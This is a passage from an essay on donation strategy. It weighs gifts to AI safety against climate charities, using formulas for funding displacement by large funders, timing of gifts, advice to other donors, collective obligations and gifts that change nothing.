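Suppose the donor gives $10,000 to an AI safety charity worth 10 units per dollar, and a large funder responds by cutting its grant by $5,000, so d is one half. If the funder puts the $5,000 into work worth 6 units per dollar, the gift is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 units per dollar. If that work is worth only 3 units per dollar, the gift is worth 6.5.

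The difference could change the donor's decision. A climate charity worth 7, with no displacement, would be worse than the AI safety charity if the funder's alternative is worth 6, but better if the alternative is worth 3. Climate gifts can displace money too, so a fair comparison applies the formula to both charities.

A gift can also attract money from other funders, which makes d negative. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an example in which a charity spends $5,000 on a "magic pill", which leads a government to spend another $5,000 on it. The combined $10,000 saves 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so the charity's $5,000 saves an additional 750, at about $6.67 each. In the formula, the programme saves 0.1 lives per dollar, the government's alternative saves 0.05, and d is −1, so each of the charity's dollars saves 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives,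 which again gives 750 in total.

The table shows what the gift to the AI safety charity is worth, per dollar, for different values of d.

| Response of the other funder | d | Alternative worth 6 | Alternative worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the gift | −1 | 14 | 17 |
| Doesn't respond | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Withdraws a fifth of the gift | 0.2 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Withdraws half of the gift | 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
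| Withdraws the whole gift | 1 | 6 | 3 |

When a large funder no longer needs to pay for one grant, it will usually put the money into the best project it had not yet funded, so *a* is roughly the return on the funder's marginal grant. Displacement therefore reduces the donor's impact most when the donor's chosen charity is far better than that grant. These are also the charities a large funder is most likely to fund anyway, so the charity that everyone recommends may be a poor choice for a small donor.

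The other funder might also save the money and never spend it usefully. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* describes a simple model of donors who gave to global health charities that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. The model assumed a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, and counted any money unspent when such AI arrived as wasted. On those assumptions, the gifts were worth only 55% of what the donors had first thought. Coefficient has since sped up its spending, which should reduce this loss. But the same reasoning applies to AI safety, because money can't prevent a catastrophe if it arrives after the catastrophe or after the danger has passed.

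### How Coefficient Giving responds to other donors

Coefficient Giving is the funder most likely to respond to an AI safety gift. The EA Forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* says Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. By the bulletin's figures, its share of the field's philanthropy will fall from about 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, as Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expand. But Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so its influence extends beyond its own grants.

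Nobody seems to have measured how much Coefficient cuts a grant when other people give to the same charity. Even in global health, where better data exist, GiveWell relies on judgement. It told a reader that because it has to make a decision, it picks a best guess, such as 20%, for how much a grant diverts other funders' money, and publishes ranges to show its uncertainty. An AI safety donor has less data and should check whether the decision changes as d goes from 0 to one half.

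The reasons that one of Coefficient's grantmakers gave for good organisations' funding gaps, in a reply under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, suggest different values of d:

- If an organisation wants a wider range of funders, a gift should displace very little, since Coefficient can't meet that need itself.
- A gift for work below Coefficient's required return won't displace its money either, but the donor needs some reason to rate the work more highly than Coefficient does.
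- Organisations that are waiting for a review, or have found new uses for money since their last grant, can start sooner with a gift, though Coefficient may give less when it gets to them.

The grantmaker added that an organisation that seems short of money may recently have won a large grant that outsiders haven't heard about. A donor can ask the charity whether it has a pending application with Coefficient, whether it limits Coefficient's share of its income, and what it would do with another $10,000. Charities have a reason to give encouraging answers, but a specific plan is more convincing than a general appeal.

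If a charity limits the share of its income that comes from Coefficient, a small donor's gift can bring in more Coefficient money instead of displacing it. Suppose a charity wants no more than half its income from Coefficient and has $500,000 from everyone else. It can accept up to $500,000 from Coefficient, and another $10,000 from a small donor would let it accept $10,000 more. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025 that in such cases a dollar from another funder unlocks about a dollar from Good Ventures. This works only if the charity has reached its limit and Coefficient would like to give more.

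Matching is most likely in policy work, where a group's funders affect how much influence it has. Coefficient says, for example, that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. The number of donors can also matter, and a larger grant from Coefficient doesn't increase it. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, the Secure AI Project, an American policy group, is especially keen to attract individual donors "at any amount", because they would show that it has broad support.

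Coefficient claims it can find grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones, but that is less relevant here. The claim is about its recommendations to donors it advises, and it offers that service to people giving at least $250,000 a year. Someone with $10,000 can look for the same kinds of funding gap, but without Coefficient's private information about which charities have them.

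Coefficient's approach to global health suggests that displacement may sometimes do little harm. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that if Coefficient's minimum return differed from GiveWell's, Coefficient could do more good by moving money to whichever was higher. It plans to keep watching both and to adjust its grants if they diverge. If a funder does this well, the money that a small gift displaces goes to work about as good as the charity's own next project. In the formula, a is then about equal to r, so the gift is worth about r whatever d is. AI safety grants are much harder to compare than global health grants, so the returns are unlikely to match as closely.

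### Whether to give this year or wait

The marginal return on AI safety grants may fall as the field grows. If its funding doubled over the next two years and returns were logarithmic, a dollar given then would do half as much good as a dollar given now. A donor who invested $10,000 at 5% a year for those two years would have $11,025 to give, which would do as much good as about $5,500 given today.

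Coefficient uses this reasoning to justify spending faster. It wants to spread useful spending evenly over time, so each year's best opportunities receive money, and it now expects other funders to give much more in later years. It also argues in its September update on AI and biosecurity that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It suggests that new AI wealth could therefore achieve more if earlier donors have already helped the field grow.

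But the new money may never arrive. Coefficient says it is "quite possible" that the expected funding for global health won't materialise, since it depends on volatile assets, and much of the new money for AI safety depends on the same kind of wealth. A dollar would do twice as much good if AI safety funding halved, and half as much if it doubled. If the two were equally likely, a dollar given later would do 25% more good on average than one given now. Leaving aside interest and the benefit of early growth, giving now is better only if the chance of doubling is above two-thirds.

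An older forecast suggests how quickly the best time to give can change. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, posted on the EA Forum around the end of 2024, predicted that other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years, so giving before they did could be especially valuable. Funding has since grown as predicted, which weakens the case for filling those particular gaps. The post also said that later opportunities might be even better if researchers found ways to spend large sums on alignment. Coefficient now hopes Resolution will do this with its $160 million.

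For a donor who thinks AI risk is serious, giving this year seems better than waiting. Saving $10,000 wouldn't protect the whole field from a crash, and work funded later may come too late if AI advances as quickly as many people in the field expect. A small group that can't easily take more of Coefficient's money looks like a better choice than a large one waiting for its next grant.

### Donors and campaigners in other positions

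A donor committed to climate doesn't need to compare it with AI safety. In the earlier example, moving $10,000 from an average climate charity to the best one raises the donation's value from 7,000 units to 70,000. That gain of 63,000 units is more than twice what a flexible donor gains by moving from the best climate charity to the best AI safety charity. The climate donor should look for gaps that other climate funders are unlikely to fill, such as those Breakthrough Energy left when it stopped supporting American policy groups.

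Someone who advises many donors has a different problem. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* points out that people who try to influence other people's giving should pay close attention to what the money would otherwise have done. The value of advice is the difference between the gift the client makes and the one the client would have made without it:

value of advice = money moved × (return on the new gift − return on the old gift)

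If an adviser persuades a client to move $100,000 from the best climate charity (7) to the best AI safety charity (10), that adds 300,000 units. Moving the same sum from an average climate charity (0.7) to the best one adds 630,000. Moving it from the average climate charity to the best AI safety charity adds 930,000, but fewer clients would probably agree, since participants in Berman and colleagues' studies followed the evidence more readily when the causes were similar. The adviser does more good by recommending the best climate charity if at least 1.5 times as many clients would follow that advice as would switch to AI safety. An adviser who gives only to AI safety could recommend climate charities for this reason without being inconsistent.

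A donor large enough to change marginal returns should sometimes split a gift when a small donor with the same views should not. Suppose two donors, one with $500 million and one with $10,000, both think climate's combined scale and tractability is seven times that of AI safety. If climate philanthropy totals $15 billion and AI safety funding totals $1.8 billion, the return to the next dollar is slightly higher in AI safety (1/1.8 compared with 7/15). The small donor should therefore give everything to AI safety. The large donor should split the gift, because giving all $500 million to AI safety would push its marginal return below climate's.

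But the large donor's first $340 million or so to AI safety would lower its return to that of climate. After that, the donor should give seven dollars to climate for each additional dollar to AI safety, which keeps the two returns equal. In total, the donor would give roughly $360 million to AI safety and $140 million to climate. This split ignores displacement, though a $360 million gift would lead Coefficient and others to reconsider their own plans.

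*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* makes a similar distinction in global health. It advises people who give thousands to carry on as before, and people who give millions to help build organisations that can absorb next year's money. The post's author discloses running a fund that might benefit from this advice. In AI safety, where a shortage of grantmakers holds up spending, a large donor could hire more of them. This would also give charities a source of funding that doesn't depend on Coefficient's judgement.

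A citizen who lobbies for new public money for AI safety doesn't have to show that climate budgets are too large, or that anyone could redirect them. It is enough that the new spending would do more good than whatever the government gives up to pay for it. That might be a tax cut, a road or a little extra borrowing. The expected value is

chance of success × amount × (return on AI safety − return on what the government gives up)

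If one person's lobbying raised the chance of a $100 million programme by one in 10,000, it would add $10,000 to expected AI safety spending, as much as the donor's gift. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and most letters to politicians probably achieve much less. But asking for new money rather than climate money avoids a fight with climate groups, and some of them might support the request.

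A citizen who asks for public AI safety funding can't control where the finance ministry finds the money, and it could still come out of a climate programme. Asking for a specific source, such as a levy on AI companies, would reduce that risk but give those companies a reason to oppose the funding.

### If everyone reasoned this way

The marginal argument for giving to AI safety, the more neglected cause, holds only at present budgets. If every donor moved to it, AI safety could end up with too much money and climate with too little. If a million donors each gave it $10,000, they would add $10 billion, and AI safety would have $11.8 billion compared with climate philanthropy's $15 billion. The returns on the next donation to each cause would then be much closer together. When returns fall smoothly, donors who each give where the next dollar does most will eventually equalise returns, just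 as a planner in charge of all the money would.

Donors could still overshoot if they all acted at once on old figures. A donor who relied on Coefficient's 20-to-1 ratio from October 2025, for example, would overestimate AI safety's advantage by a factor of two or three. Donors should consider what others will probably give this year as well as what they gave last year.

In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019), the philosopher Alexander Dietz presents a harder case. Two people each choose between GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, and a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. The campaign succeeds only if both support it.

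| | Second donor chooses GiveDirectly | Second donor chooses the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **First donor chooses GiveDirectly** | Two people escape poverty | One person escapes poverty |
| **First donor chooses the campaign** | One person escapes poverty | Millions of people escape poverty |

If both choose GiveDirectly, neither can do more good by switching alone, yet together they have left millions of people in poverty. Dietz concludes that a group can have an obligation to do the most good it can, in addition to its members' own obligations. Some philosophers reply that only organised groups can have obligations. Dietz thinks effective altruists may be organised enough, since they share values and often work together.

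Dietz calls effective altruism "incomplete" rather than mistaken and leaves individual obligations as they are, so he doesn't tell a lone donor to support a campaign that will fail. He cites a proof by the philosopher Donald Regan that when a group achieves the best outcome it can, each member has done the most good possible given what the others did. If any member could have done more good by acting differently, the group could have achieved a better outcome.

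Dietz suggests reaching that outcome through "team reasoning", in which people ask what the group should do and then do their part. Team reasoners can still be cautious and act only if they expect others to join in. A donor could do this with a conditional pledge, such as promising $10,000 to a campaign only if others commit the remaining $990,000 it needs.

The objection matters to the choice between climate and AI safety only if one cause has a project that needs many donors and is close to getting them. Both have political campaigns of this kind, so the example alone doesn't favour either. But Dietz gives a good reason to be careful with neglectedness. Political campaigns attract attention, so people who look for neglected causes may keep avoiding them, even when their combined support would be decisive. A donor who left climate because it was crowded could make this mistake if a climate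 bill needed only a little more support to pass.

Dietz admits it is hard to know whether such a chance exists. He doubts that the $25 million members of Giving What We Can had donated by then could have changed the result of the Brexit referendum or the 2016 American election, because Hillary Clinton outspent Donald Trump by about $370 million and still lost.

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, finds Dietz's criticism less promising than it seems and instead questions effective altruists' research methods. He objects to their assumption that returns diminish and that neglected fields still have easy gains. This challenges the marginal argument more directly, because it denies that a small budget implies a high return. If Broi is right, the general case for AI safety based on low spending is weaker, but a donor can partly avoid the problem by judging a charity's next project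 on its own evidence.

### Gifts that change nothing

Budolfson and Spears, a philosopher and an economist, write the good done by a donation as a product of three terms:

good per dollar donated = (change in good ÷ change in activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in donations)

If any of the three terms is zero, the product is zero, however highly the charity ranks on the other two. Budolfson and Spears call this the "hidden zero problem" and think the last term is the most likely to be zero. For example, a large funder might decide that an AI safety charity should have exactly $5 million and make up whatever other donors don't give. A $10,000 gift would then leave the charity's budget unchanged.

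In the displacement formula, d is 1 here, so the gift is worth a. It is worthless only if the large funder would waste the money or never spend it. But the donor has in effect given $10,000 to the large funder, and should ask whether that is a good use of the money.

The middle term is zero if a charity already has all the money it can use. An AI safety charity that can't find another researcher, for example, may just add the gift to its reserves. The first term is zero if the extra activity makes no difference, as when nobody reads a report, and it can also be negative. One commenter on Coefficient's recruitment post thought the organization's past grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A climate charity can also have a term that is zero without donors noticing, for instance when it campaigns for a law that would have passed anyway.

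A related problem is that charities often expand in steps. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that the way effective altruists assess charities depends on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts, and calls this the problem of marginalism. Suppose a charity hires one researcher for every $200,000 it raises. Most $10,000 gifts would not lead it to hire anyone, but about one in 20 would complete a $200,000 block and lead it to hire a researcher. If the donor has no idea how close the charity is to its next hire, the expected value of a $10,000 gift is a twentieth of a researcher, the same as if the charity could hire in tiny fractions.

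This reply fails if a large funder decides how many researchers the charity will hire, because small gifts then never complete a block, however many people make them. The donor would do better to choose a project that $10,000 would fully fund, or a charity whose staff can say what they would do with the money.

### Donors who doubt the risk or the work

AI safety's smaller budget isn't enough to make it the better choice for donors who think that advanced AI is unlikely to cause severe harm, or that the work meant to prevent it doesn't help. Under logarithmic returns, a field with a tenth of another's money needs at least a tenth of its combined scale and tractability to be the better choice. Climate philanthropy is 7 to 10 times as large as AI safety philanthropy this year, so a donor who thinks that doubling AI safety philanthropy would do less than a tenth as much good as doubling climate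 philanthropy should give to climate.

A donor may also be unsure of AI safety's k. Suppose they see a 10% chance that it is five times climate's and a 90% chance that it is zero. The expected k is then half of climate's, and with a funding ratio of 8, the next dollar is still worth four times as much in AI safety as in climate. If the chance is only 1%, the expected k is a twentieth of climate's, and the next dollar is worth 0.4 times as much. Some donors would reject the gamble even at 10%, because they would rather be fairly sure of doing some good than have a small chance of doing a great deal.

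Doubts about the size of the risk call for different evidence than doubts about whether safety research helps. The UK AI Security Institute has adopted the kind of work Redwood pioneered, which might persuade someone who thinks the research is useless but should hardly affect someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. A donor who is still convinced that k is zero should give the $10,000 to the best climate charity, or to another cause, even if AI safety has almost no money.
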